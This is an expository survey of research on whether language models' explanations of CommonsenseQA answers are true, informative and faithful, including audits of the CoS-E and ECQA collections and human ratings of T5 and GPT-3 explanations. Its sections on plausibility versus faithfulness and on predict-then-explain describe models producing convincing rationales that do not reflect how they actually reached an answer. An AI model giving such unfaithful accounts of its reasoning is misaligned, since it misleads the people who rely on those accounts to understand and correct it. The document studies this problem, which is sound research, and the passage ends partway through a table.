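# Validity of model-generated explanations for commonsense question answers

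## What it means for an explanation of a commonsense answer to be valid

Commonsense question answering is the task of answering questions about everyday life that most adults could answer without looking anything up, such as where people use glue sticks or what happens to a ball with a hole in it. Language models, programs that produce text by predicting the next word, now answer such questions well and can also write a sentence or paragraph giving a reason for the answer. Researchers call this text either an explanation or a rationale.

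An explanation of a commonsense answer can be invalid in several ways. Its statements may be false. They may be true but add nothing to what the question and answer already contain. Or they may be true and helpful but unrelated to how the model arrived at its answer. These failures require different tests, and a result about one does not apply to the others.

### CommonsenseQA

Much of the research draws on *CommonsenseQA*, a collection of multiple-choice questions. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built it from ConceptNet, a public database that stores everyday facts as pairs of concepts joined by a relation (a gambler is "capable of" losing money). They took one concept, such as a river, and three others that stand in the same relation to it, such as a waterfall, a bridge and a valley. A paid online worker then wrote three questions about the river, one for each of the three concepts,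 which had to be the only right answer. Since all three belong with rivers, a loose association between words should not be enough to choose among them. The worker then added two wrong choices to each question, one from ConceptNet and one of their own.

Two other workers then answered each question, and Talmor and colleagues kept the question if at least one picked the intended answer. The final dataset has 12,247 of the 16,242 questions that workers wrote. The gold answer is the choice the dataset marks as correct.

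Two versions of CommonsenseQA are in use. Version 1.0 gives three choices per question and version 1.11 gives five, as Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) note in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. Scores on the two are not comparable, because random guessing is right a third of the time on version 1.0 and a fifth of the time on version 1.11. On five-choice questions, the majority vote of five people matched the gold answer 88.9% of the time. Recent models score about the same: in *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 91.0% for SII-Decision-27B and 89.0% for Jev on a sample of 200 CommonsenseQA questions. Both models return a choice directly, without writing any reasoning.

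A model's correct choice among five answers does not show why it chose that answer. Talmor and colleagues examined this in BERT, the strongest model they tested, using a sample of 100 questions. BERT got 77.7% right where the wording hinted at the answer. One such question asks what a person who laughs after a surprise has a good sense of. Anyone who knows the phrase "sense of humor" can answer it without knowing anything about people. Where the right answer had to meet two conditions and a wrong choice met only one, BERT got 23.8% right, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Its overall score of 55.9% rose to 92.3% when random wrong choices replaced the difficult ones.

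The same worry applies to models newer than BERT. In *VarBench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave CommonsenseQA questions new answer choices and retested thirteen small open models, all of which lost between 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points of accuracy. Some of the models may have seen the original questions in training, or the new choices may have been harder; the experiment does not separate the two. The best of eight frontier models scored 80.3% on *BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 brainteasers that people find trivial. The paper attributes the errors to a reliance on surface cues that usually give the right answer. On an ordinary question, nobody would notice this reliance because the answer would be right.

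In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 open models on four other commonsense benchmarks and on eight tasks that call for similar everyday inference. The benchmark scores consistently predicted performance on only a few of those tasks.

Rajani and colleagues began collecting explanations because it was unclear to them how models reasoned about CommonsenseQA and how much they drew on knowledge of the world. They built the CoS-E collection by paying workers to write down why each gold answer was the best choice. A later collection, ECQA, covers the same questions in more detail. Models could then learn from these explanations to write their own.

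### One question and three explanations

One CommonsenseQA question asks what would not be true of a basketball that had a hole in it but kept its general shape. The choices are "punctured", "popular in america", "full of air", "gone" and "round", and the gold answer is "full of air". The three explanations that follow are invented examples, not model output.

> A basketball is solid rubber all the way through, so it is never full of air.

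This reason is false, but it favours the gold answer, so a reader who checked only whether it led to the right choice would accept it. An explanation is correct if its statements are true and they support the answer given. Both conditions are necessary. For example, "basketballs bounce" is true but does not support the answer.

> A basketball that had a hole in it but kept its shape would not be full of air.

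Nothing in this sentence is wrong, but it is a vacuous explanation because it only rewrites the question as a statement with the answer filled in. It lacks background knowledge, meaning a fact that is not in the question or the choices and that helps to show why the answer is right. It therefore would not help someone who did not already know why a hole matters.

> A basketball is firm because the air inside is at a higher pressure than the air outside, and a hole lets that air escape.

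This explanation is true and supplies the missing fact, but it could still be unfaithful. The model may have picked "full of air" because "hole" and "air" often occur together in writing about balls and tyres, because it had ruled out the other choices, or because it had seen the question and its answer in training. In each case, it could produce the same sentence about pressure, having learned it from the many texts that explain punctures, so readers can't tell from the sentence alone whether the explanation is faithful.

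An explanation can also be invalid but faithful. Suppose a model answers "round" and explains that a ball with a hole in it collapses. The model has overlooked a condition in the question, and its explanation is invalid. But the explanation may still be a faithful account of the mistake, which could help someone trying to repair the model.

Whether an explanation is correct can depend on how literally it is read. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) quotes a worker's explanation for this question as an example of helpful background knowledge: "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it." Most readers would accept it, but taken literally it is false. An open jar has air in it, and so does a punctured ball that has kept its shape, though the ball has lost pressure. "Full of air" is right only in the everyday sense of "pumped up",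 so anyone who rates explanations of it has to decide how strictly to read them.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers were conflating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's actual reasoning. In that situation, an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst possible outcome.

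The distinction rules out some obvious ways of testing faithfulness. People's ratings cannot measure it, because raters do not know how the model reached its answer, and if they did, they would not need the explanation. Gold answers cannot measure it either, because a faithful method has to account for a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject users' success as evidence. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system decides.

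Tests of faithfulness therefore have to look at what the model does, and they need some assumption that links behaviour to reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in earlier work:

- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if it reasons about them similarly, so its explanations should be similar as well. A model that explains the basketball answer by escaping air should not explain the same answer about a football by the colour of the leather.
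- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is harder to believe, since one model might get by on knowledge and another on a good memory.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Tests of highlighted words rely on this, and it has less bearing on explanations in free text.

Tests built on such assumptions are better at showing that a method is unfaithful than that it is faithful. A single counterexample is enough to show unfaithfulness, but confirming faithfulness would require checks on an enormous range of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail a standard of perfect faithfulness, because any explanation simplifies and will differ somewhere from the model's actual process. They call instead for measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. That seems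 the only workable standard for a one-sentence explanation of what a large neural network did.

### Which comes first, the answer or the explanation

Rajani and colleagues tried generating explanations both before and after the answer. In explain-then-predict, which they call reasoning, they trained the language model GPT to take a question and its choices, followed by the words "commonsense says", and continue with an explanation. BERT then used the question, choices and explanation to pick an answer. This reached 72.6% accuracy on the development questions of version 1.0, against 63.8% for BERT without explanations. In predict-then-explain, which they call rationalization, GPT was given the question, the choices and the chosen answer, followed by the word "because", and completed the sentence.

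Predict-then-explain cannot guarantee faithfulness, because the model produces the answer first, so the explanation cannot have led to it. The explanation might still accurately report how the model reached its answer, but training does not reward that accuracy. The model learns to imitate what people wrote in defence of gold answers, and those people knew nothing about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg single out this kind of system as one where plausibility dominates.

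Explain-then-predict seems safer because the explanation is written early enough to influence the answer, and the gain of nearly nine points suggests that it did. But the answering model also sees the question and the choices, so it may ignore the explanation on any given question. It may also use the explanation in a way no reader would guess, such as by matching a word in it to a word in one of the choices. If a single model does both jobs, it could have effectively settled on an answer before it started writing the explanation. The same doubts apply to chain of thought, the reasoning text that many language models write before a final answer. Researchers test it by cutting or altering the text to see whether the answer changes. When a system's makers call it "inherently interpretable", Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating that label as a claim until someone has verified it, and their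 advice applies equally to a model that explains first.

### Agreement between raters

Whether an explanation is correct, and whether it adds anything, are matters for human judgement, and people disagree. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose two raters each label 90% of explanations "vacuous", entirely at random. They will agree on 82% of them by luck (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement statistics correct for this. Fleiss's kappa does so for a group of raters who sort items into categories:

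kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the two raters had agreed on 91% of the explanations, kappa would be 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale but also handles missing ratings and ordered ratings, where a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

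Agreement between raters depends a good deal on who they are. When Sun and colleagues asked online workers whether CoS-E explanations gave away the answer, kappa was 0.30. When three of the researchers made the same judgement on 100 explanations, it was 0.84, presumably because they had a clearer shared idea of what counted as giving away the answer. High agreement does not show that the raters are right, because they may share a misconception.

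### Gold answers that people doubt

An explanation has to defend some answer, and the gold answer is not always a good one. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024) took 125 questions from CommonsenseQA and paired each question with each of its five choices separately. Five people rated each pair from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Nobody rated more than one choice for the same question, so raters could not compare choices. The gold answer did not get the highest average rating in 28 of the 125 questions (22.4%). Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.64.

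The 28 gold answers are not necessarily wrong. Palta and colleagues also asked people to pick the best choice from all five shown together, and the majority's pick matched the gold answer in over 87% of cases, with an alpha of 0.71. With only five ratings per choice, a small gap between two good choices may be noise, and with a sample of 125, the 22.4% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. All the raters also lived in the United States, and common sense varies between places.

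Still, Palta and colleagues read the 28 questions and found faults in most of them, mainly ambiguity and answer choices that do not fit the question. One asks what you might do plenty of when you watch a film with friends, and "enjoy stories", "pass time" and "have fun" are all acceptable. Another asks what a person would need to do if their captain died at sea, and its choices are "cross street", "have a party", "experience life", "cross road" and "man crew". GPT-4 matched the gold answer on 59.3% of the doubtful questions and 92.0% of the rest. The basketball question also has a weakness, because a ball that has kept its shape is not "gone" either.

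This makes the gold answer hard to explain. For the film question, a writer can easily say something true in favour of one of the three good choices, but it will not rule out the other two. For the captain question, hardly any true statement supports any of the choices. The writer, whether a person or a model, then has to stretch the facts, restate the question or argue against the alternatives. Rajani and colleagues saw workers argue against the alternatives on some questions, and concluded that these were hard even for people to reason about. Some false and vacuous explanations therefore result from flawed questions.

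A study that accepts only explanations of the gold answer may also wrongly reject good explanations. If the choice most people find most likely is not the gold answer, a model that picks it and gives a true, informative reason will be counted as failing. It would help to report results separately for questions where the gold answer is also the most plausible choice. This would not be cheap. Palta and colleagues spent $1,052 on annotations for 250 questions, half of them from another dataset, and consider the method hard to run on a whole collection.

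## Audits of the human-written explanations in CoS-E and ECQA

Researchers have trained models on human-written explanations and have often scored a model's explanation by how closely it matches a human one. Faults in the human explanations can therefore affect both what a model learns and how researchers score it. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, call CommonsenseQA one of the most popular datasets in research on explaining language models, so such faults can affect many studies. The two collections of explanations for its questions, CoS-E and ECQA, differ greatly in quality.

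### How Rajani and colleagues collected CoS-E

Rajani and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a question, its choices, the gold answer and the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The "predicted output" was the gold answer, not a model's prediction. The worker highlighted the words in the question that justified this answer and then wrote a short explanation based on them.

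Only one worker explained each question, so Rajani and colleagues had no second explanation to compare it with and relied on simple checks. Workers could not continue on the web page until they had highlighted something and written an explanation of at least four words that did not just copy a stretch of the question or the choices. The researchers later replaced explanations that followed a template, such as those calling the answer "the only option that is correct", with newly collected ones.

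None of these checks covers an explanation's content. The vacuous sentence about the basketball and the false one about solid rubber would both pass all of them. Rajani and colleagues acknowledged that many explanations were still noisy, but considered them good enough for their main purpose, training a language model.

In version 1.0 of CoS-E, 58% of the explanations contain the gold answer. This is not a fault in itself, since people who explain an answer usually name it, but it creates leakage, meaning that a reader could pick the answer from the explanation without seeing the question. When Rajani and colleagues showed workers only the explanation and the choices, the workers found the gold answer 52% of the time. Another 23% of the explanations share no word with any of the choices.

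Version 1.0 of CoS-E has 8,560 explanations and version 1.11 has 10,962. Those in version 1.11 are less detailed, averaging 9.0 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 16.1 in version 1.0, according to *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023). The sample explanations in Rajani and colleagues' paper introducing CoS-E read well, but they belong to questions with three choices, the format used in version 1.0. For a question about why nobody could understand a drunk man, with the answer "slurred speech", the worker wrote: "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking." Version 1.11 of CommonsenseQA came out shortly before Rajani and colleagues finished their paper, so they may have had to collect the second set of explanations in a hurry. Sun and colleagues audited version 1.11, so their results may understate the quality of version 1.0.

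### Nonsensical and copied explanations

Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, trained a model to give an explanation along with its answer, using CoS-E among other datasets. They found that many of the human explanations in CoS-E were poor or meaningless. One question asks what you fill with ink to print. The answer is "printer", and the worker's explanation is "health complications". Another question says that little Sarah thought nobody should kiss boys, and asks what she thought they had. The answer is "cooties", an imaginary disease in children's games, and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". *Cooties* is also the title of a horror comedy, so the worker had probably looked up the word and pasted part of a description of the film.

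Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) counted repeated explanations in CoS-E version 1.11 for *Teach Me to Explain*, their review of 65 datasets of explanations. "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears 529 times, always with that misspelling, and "health complications" appears 134 times. "This word is the most relevant" and close variants of it appear 522 times. Together, these three account for more than a tenth of the collection.

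Sun and colleagues found the sentence about rivers given as the explanation for 119 of the 1,221 development questions, which are used to check a model while it is being developed. The sentence fit only one of them. Another of the 119 questions is about why a teacher does not tolerate classroom noise during a test. Sun and colleagues suspect that workers used the sentence as a placeholder.

The sentence has four words, the minimum the web page was supposed to accept. "Health complications" has two, so the length check cannot have covered every explanation in version 1.11. A second worker reading the explanations would have caught both.

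Narang and colleagues also had people rate 100 of the human explanations. Five raters saw each question with its answer and explanation, and said whether the explanation supported the answer. An explanation counted as correct if most of the five said yes, and only 16% of the explanations met that standard. Human explanations from e-SNLI, a collection about whether one sentence follows from another, scored 78% under the same procedure, so strictness alone doesn't explain the low score. With 100 examples, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the rate is low even allowing for sampling error.

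### How Aggarwal and colleagues built ECQA

Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, started from the position that nobody had defined what an explanation of a commonsense answer should contain. They set four criteria:

- It is comprehensive: it includes every fact needed to explain the answer, even if the question does not mention it.
- It is refutation complete: it says why each of the other choices is wrong or less suitable.
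- It is minimal: it leaves out anything irrelevant or redundant, especially what the question already contains.
- It is coherent: it reads as connected, natural prose.

A paragraph is hard to check against such a list, so Aggarwal and colleagues split the work into two steps. The annotator first wrote a set of separate facts, called properties. Positive properties support the gold answer, and negative properties count against the other choices. Each property had to state a single fact and be necessary to explain at least one choice. The annotator then combined the properties into a paragraph, which they call the free-flow explanation.

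ECQA's main example is a question about where a frisbee in play is likely to be. The choices are "outside", "park", "roof", "tree" and "air", and the gold answer is "air". The positive property describes a frisbee as a plastic disc for skimming through the air in an outdoor game. Four negative properties address the wrong choices. A frisbee can be outside or in a park even when nobody is playing, and it can be on a roof or in a tree after play. The ECQA explanation combines these properties into a paragraph. The CoS-E explanation for the same question is "A frisbee floats on air."

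A private firm's staff wrote the explanations, and a separate team at the firm checked their quality. The researchers also made random checks. The firm gave all the questions about one concept, such as "river", to the same person. This was faster and prevented contradictions between explanations, but one person's mistaken belief about rivers could affect the explanations for every question about them.

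ECQA covers 10,962 questions, with an average of two positive and four negative properties each. Its explanatory paragraphs average 49.5 words, against 6.8 for the CoS-E explanations. Aggarwal and colleagues also counted the distinct nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that appear in an explanation but not in the question or choices. ECQA explanations average about 13.6 of these new words, and CoS-E explanations about 2.7. This count is only a rough sign of added knowledge. For example, "health complications" would count as two new words for the printer question.

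### Ratings of ECQA by human judges

Three judges rated the properties on a scale from 0 ("complete garbage") through 1 (partial reasoning) to 2 (satisfactory reasoning). Each judge read 100 examples, of which 50 were common to all three. The positive properties scored 2 in 83% of the examples, and the negative properties, which argue against the wrong choices, scored 2 in 67%.

Three other judges compared unlabeled ECQA and CoS-E explanations, shown in random order, for 100 questions. The table shows averages over the judges.

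| Aspect | ECQA better | CoS-E better | Both good | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 79.0% | 1.3% | 12.7% | 7.0% |
| Refutes the wrong choices | 84.3% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| Free of redundancy | 76.0% | 5.3% | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| Overall | 92.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.0% |

The overall preference is too large to be due to sampling chance, but the design of the comparison favours ECQA. Three of the four aspects are criteria that ECQA's annotators had tried to meet and that the workers who wrote CoS-E had never seen. For example, nobody had asked the CoS-E workers to refute the other choices. Removing the labels also could not hide which explanation was which, because one was a paragraph and the other a few words. Oddly, judges found the paragraphs less redundant than explanations a seventh as long. Perhaps they counted an irrelevant sentence as entirely redundant, or perhaps their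 general opinion of each explanation influenced their answers on every aspect.

Aggarwal and colleagues did not report kappa for these judgements, because it can be misleadingly low when nearly all ratings are the same. They instead reported Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. The average was 0.77, but this overstates agreement because they correlated each judge's scores with the average of all three judges' scores, including that judge's own.

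### The audit by Sun and colleagues

Sun and colleagues asked whether an explanation supplies background knowledge and whether it gives away the answer. These questions are narrower than whether the explanation is good. They ran several studies, which produced different figures.

The largest study covers only CoS-E. One of its researchers read all 1,221 explanations for the development questions of version 1.11 and sorted them into four groups.

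| Adds background knowledge | Gives away the answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 4.83% (59) | "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it", for the basketball question |
| Yes | Yes | 6.72% (82) | "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country", for where in Spanish-speaking North America to get great coffee |
| No | Yes | 44.80% (547) | "discount shop retail shop", for where to find a cheap book |
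| No | No | 43.65% (533) | "This word is most relevant", for why someone would like a large house |

88.45% of the explanations add no background knowledge. Only about half of these point to the right choice.

Most of the sorting depends on one person's reading. As a check, three of the researchers independently sorted 100 of the explanations, with a kappa of 0.65 for background knowledge. Paid workers who judged the same 100 agreed with the researchers on 92. Some explanations are still hard to classify. The explanation about Mexico counts as adding knowledge because it contains a fact about coffee, but that fact does not settle the question. Mexico is right because it is the only country among the choices, which include a diner and a kitchen.

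In the direct comparison, workers saw the ECQA and CoS-E explanations for 120 questions side by side and said which provided background knowledge that could help someone answer. Three workers judged each question, and the majority chose ECQA alone for 65.0% of the questions, CoS-E alone for 9.2%, both for 20.8% and neither for 5.0%. Including the "both" cases, the majority found such knowledge in ECQA's explanations for 85.8% of the questions and in CoS-E's for 30.0%. Agreement between workers was modest, with a kappa of 0.43.

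The 30.0% is more than twice the 11.55% that the sorting gives for the same version of CoS-E. With a sample of 120, the margin of error is about eight points, too small to explain the gap. Workers and researchers mostly agreed when they judged the same 100 explanations, so the difference probably comes more from the task than from who was judging. Someone comparing two explanations may give credit for any relevant remark, while someone sorting them one by one can apply a fixed definition to each. The 11.55% is the better estimate for CoS-E because it covers every development question and the researchers checked the method. No one has sorted ECQA in the same way, so its 85.8% may also be too high.

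Other percentages are also cited for these results because the paper's abstract and introduction do not match its tables. The abstract gives 88% as the share of ECQA explanations that add knowledge and 93% as the share of CoS-E explanations that do not. The introduction gives 93% as the share that add knowledge in ECQA and 12% as the share in CoS-E. Only the 12% matches the tables, where the sorting result is 11.55%. The abstract may have the two collections reversed, since 88% is the share of CoS-E explanations without background knowledge, but 93% does not match any result for either collection.

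#### Comparison with sentences that add nothing

People may say that an explanation contains useful knowledge because it is long or mentions the right answer, so Sun and colleagues also tested the same point indirectly. For 100 randomly chosen questions, they wrote explanations without background knowledge, using only the question and its choices. To match CoS-E, they turned the question into a statement containing the gold answer. To match ECQA, they added a sentence denying the wrong choices. For example, one question asks where adults use glue sticks, and the gold answer is "office". The ECQA version of the explanation is that adults use glue sticks in their offices and not in a classroom, a desk drawer, a school or a kitchen drawer.

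Workers then saw the real explanation and the empty one, and chose which they would give to someone without the necessary knowledge, such as a child or a person from another country. They could also answer that either or neither would do.

| Collection | Prefer the real explanation | Prefer the empty one | Neither | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 3% | 5% | 92% | 0% |
| ECQA | 73% | 9% | 14% | 4% |

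Kappa was 0.61, higher than in the direct comparison. For CoS-E, the empty sentence did slightly better than the real explanation, possibly because some real explanations were badly written. When the question was where a person can find clothes that aren't pants, one worker wrote "dress shop can a human find clothes that aren't pants." The empty sentence contains the same information in better English. Poor grammar may also have counted against some CoS-E explanations that did contain a useful fact, so the share that add knowledge is probably higher than 3%.

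The ECQA result is more informative because the empty explanations imitated the form of the real ones, so raters who preferred the real explanation were less likely to be responding to its length or its mention of every choice. Even so, 27% of the ECQA explanations did no better than a restatement of the question. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of these lack enough background knowledge and that raters sometimes prefer a simpler sentence.

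#### How often the explanation gives away the answer

In the direct comparison, workers judged that 83.3% of the ECQA explanations and 43.3% of the CoS-E explanations gave away the answer, though agreement on ECQA was low (kappa 0.26). In a separate test on 100 questions, workers tried to pick the answer from the explanation and the choices, without seeing the question. They could say that they could not tell, which reduced lucky guesses. They picked the right answer for 78% of the ECQA explanations and 43% of the CoS-E explanations, with a kappa of 0.73.

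ECQA's explanations are better than CoS-E's, but they also leak the answer more. Leakage doesn't make an explanation worse for a human reader, because a good argument for an answer will normally reveal it. It matters when researchers give the explanation to a model and treat a rise in accuracy as evidence that the explanation was informative, since the model may only be copying the answer.

### False statements in informative explanations

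None of these studies separately measured whether the explanations are true. Narang and colleagues asked whether an explanation supports the answer, which a false statement can do. Aggarwal and colleagues asked for satisfactory reasoning. Sun and colleagues leave factual accuracy to future work. In their audit, an explanation could count as adding background knowledge and still be wrong.

Both collections contain false statements. For the glue stick question, the CoS-E explanation is "offices employ only Adults", but some teenagers have office jobs. The ECQA explanation for the same question includes "Adults don't go to classroom and school", though every school has adult teachers. Another question asks what the kids had done before they failed to clean up, and its answer is "play with toys". To exclude "play games", the ECQA annotator wrote that playing games practically does not involve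 the hands.

The requirement to refute every wrong choice encourages this kind of error. Teachers do use glue sticks in classrooms, so "classroom" is a good answer to the question and no true statement rules it out. The annotator still had to write at least one property for each choice. Even the frisbee example has this weakness. A frisbee can be in a park when nobody is playing, but this does not make a park an unlikely place for a game. Other annotators avoided the problem by writing statements with no substance, such as "Skydive is an irrelevant answer" for a question about what people do early in the day. This may partly explain why the negative properties got lower marks than the positive ones.

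Annotators rarely objected to the question itself, marking only 32 of the 10,962 questions (0.3%) as ambiguous. In the sample by Palta and colleagues, the gold answer was not the highest-rated choice for 22.4% of the questions. The two figures measure different things, since a clear question can still have a doubtful gold answer. But a gap this large suggests that people who see the gold answer first and have to defend it seldom question it.

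### Explanations of the gold answer and explanations of a model

Aggarwal and colleagues state that their ECQA explanations are for the gold answer, without regard to any model. The same is true of CoS-E, although its prompt contains the words "predicted output". The explanations also don't record how a person arrived at the answer, because the writers were given it and then argued for it, which is the human equivalent of predict-then-explain.

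A model's explanation can therefore closely resemble these texts without being faithful, since the model may only have learned how such explanations sound. A faithful explanation can also be very different from them. For example, a model might answer "classroom" to the glue stick question and write that glue sticks are common in classrooms. That could be its actual reason, but the explanation will score badly against a human text that argues for "office".

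Resemblance to the human explanations in CoS-E is also a poor measure of quality. Narang and colleagues wrote their own explanations for some of its questions and compared them with the collection using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many short sequences of words two texts share. Their explanations scored 0.51, while those of their larger model scored 5.17. They attributed the gap to the model having picked up accidental features of the collection, rather than to its explanations being better. Yao and colleagues argue against treating human explanations as a gold standard, since two people can explain the same answer correctly in quite different words. They prefer to judge explanations by how much they help a model to answer, and by that measure even CoS-E has some value, though less than ECQA.

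Wiegreffe and Marasović list three uses for collections of this kind: giving models more to learn from when they are trained to answer, training models to write explanations, and evaluating how plausible those explanations are. They do not list testing faithfulness, which requires explanations of a model's own answers. Researchers can still use the questions in these collections to get such explanations. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) does this with questions from ECQA. The prompt gives the model its selected answer, its explanation and feedback on that explanation, then asks for a better one. Because the answer is the model's own, whether right or wrong, researchers can change the question and check whether the model's choice still fits the reason it gave.

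## Human ratings of explanations written by models

The most direct way to judge a model's explanations is to ask people to rate them. The ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, but raters who are asked the right questions can also judge whether an explanation is true or adds knowledge.

In the earliest study, raters accepted 30% of a model's explanations. In a later one, raters considered about 97% to be true. Models improved considerably between the two studies, but the raters also answered different questions about the explanations. Researchers also differ in what they compare the explanations with, and in whether they have the model explain its own answer or a gold answer they supply.

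### Models trained on CoS-E and ECQA

Narang and colleagues trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on CoS-E. It learned to write its own answer and then explain it, which is the predict-then-explain order. It chose the gold answer for 82.7% of the development questions.

Five people rated each of 100 model-written explanations, using the same procedure as for the human ones, which asks only whether the explanation supports the answer. Each batch of ten included a check question with a known answer, and the researchers replaced a rater's ratings for the batch if the rater got that question wrong. A majority of the five raters accepted 30% of the model's explanations, compared with 16% of the human ones in CoS-E. Narang and colleagues report these majority ratings but no statistic for agreement between raters.

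The researchers concluded that the model was at a human or superhuman level at explaining the datasets they studied. For CoS-E, this means only that the model did better than a dataset full of nonsensical and copied text. A model can do that by writing a relevant sentence every time. Seventy of the model's 100 explanations still failed, although they only had to support the answer, not be true or informative.

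CoS-E may also have taught the model little beyond the form of an explanation. When Narang and colleagues trained the model on 100 explanations instead of thousands, accuracy and BLEU stayed about the same, and the explanations looked similar in quality. In another experiment, the model learned to explain from e-SNLI alone and then explained CommonsenseQA answers. The paper shows four hand-picked results, and two only restate the question. Asked what rubber toy filled with helium will make a child happy, the model answered "balloon" and explained that "balloon is a toy filled with helium." A rater asked only whether this supports the answer has no reason to reject it.

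Sun and colleagues instead asked raters whether explanations added knowledge. They trained a much smaller version of T5 to write explanations, once on CoS-E and once on ECQA. The model received the question and the choices but not the gold answer, and it wrote the explanation before choosing an answer. For 120 questions, three workers compared each model explanation with the human one from the same collection and said which provided background knowledge that could help someone answer. The table shows the majority verdicts.

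| Collection | Human only | Model only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 28.3% | 20.0% | 17.5% | 34.2% |
| ECQA | 43.4% | 22.5% | 19.2% | 15.0% |

Counting the "both" cases, workers found background knowledge in 37.5% of the explanations from the model trained on CoS-E and 41.7% of those from the model trained on ECQA. The difference is five questions out of 120, too few to show that one model was better. The human explanations scored higher in both comparisons, at 45.8% for CoS-E and 62.6% for ECQA.

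Those human percentages also depend on what the explanations are compared with. When workers compared the two human collections with each other, using the same explanations for the same 120 questions, they found background knowledge in 30.0% of the CoS-E explanations and 85.8% of the ECQA ones. An ECQA paragraph looks more informative next to a few broken words from CoS-E than next to another paragraph of similar length. The model's 37.5% and 41.7% presumably depend on the comparison too. Sorting the human CoS-E explanations one by one had given only 11.55%, so the model trained on CoS-E would probably also score much lower if its explanations were sorted that way.

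Workers also judged that 64.2% of the ECQA-trained model's explanations revealed the correct answer, compared with 89.2% of the human ones. ECQA explanations normally name an answer and defend it, so the lower figure suggests that many of the model's explanations defended a wrong choice or none at all. Such an explanation can contain true background facts, and so count as informative, while leading the reader to the wrong answer.

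### GPT-3 compared with human writers

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel et al., 2022) tested whether a larger model could write good explanations without further training. The model was GPT-3, which has about 175 billion parameters, in a version not trained to follow instructions. The prompt contained 8 to 24 examples, each with a question, its gold answer and an explanation, followed by a new question and its gold answer for GPT-3 to explain.

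For each of 250 questions, three workers saw the gold answer, GPT-3's explanation and a human explanation, and picked the one that better explained the answer. The researchers ran the comparison twice, first with example explanations from CoS-E or ECQA, and then with examples they had written. The percentages are shares of the 750 individual judgements, and alpha is Krippendorff's alpha.

| Source of the examples | Compared with | Prefer GPT-3 | Tie | Prefer human | Alpha |
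|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | CoS-E | 44.8% | 34.9% | 20.3% | 0.5 |
| ECQA | ECQA | 34.4% | 12.9% | 52.7% | 0.2 |
| The researchers | CoS-E | 78.9% | 13.9% | 7.2% | 0.5 |
| The researchers | ECQA | 45.7% | 9.7% | 44.5% | 0.4 |

When prompted with the researchers' examples, GPT-3 wrote explanations that easily beat those in CoS-E and matched those in ECQA. Workers also directly compared these explanations with ones GPT-3 wrote when prompted with CoS-E examples. They preferred the set based on the researchers' examples in 79.6% of judgements and the set based on CoS-E in only 6.9%. GPT-3 had also copied faults from CoS-E, including the misspelling in "rivers flow trough valleys". Such a rating therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a different prompt can change it considerably.

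The tie with ECQA is less impressive than it looks, because workers did not see the wrong choices. Wiegreffe and colleagues hid them so that workers would not doubt the gold answer. But ECQA's annotators had to explain why each wrong choice was wrong, and a reader who cannot see the choices may find those explanations irrelevant. The researchers acknowledge that this may have biased the judgements slightly against ECQA.

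Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2022) studied prompted explanations at about the same time in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues' summary, GPT-3 did better than smaller models, but workers still found its explanations less plausible than those in the datasets. This agrees with the ECQA comparison in which the examples came from the dataset. Marasović and colleagues considered only questions the model answered correctly, so its explanations may look better than they would on a full sample.

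### What raters accept

A preference for one explanation over another does not show that either is good. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which three workers rated each explanation separately. Workers first saw the explanation without its question and judged whether it was true and grammatical. They then saw the question and the gold answer, and judged whether the explanation gave new information and, if so, whether that information was relevant to justifying the answer. In a separate round, workers judged whether the explanation was acceptable overall. Scores range from −1 to 1.

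| Question | GPT-3 | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Is it grammatical? | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Does it give new information? | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
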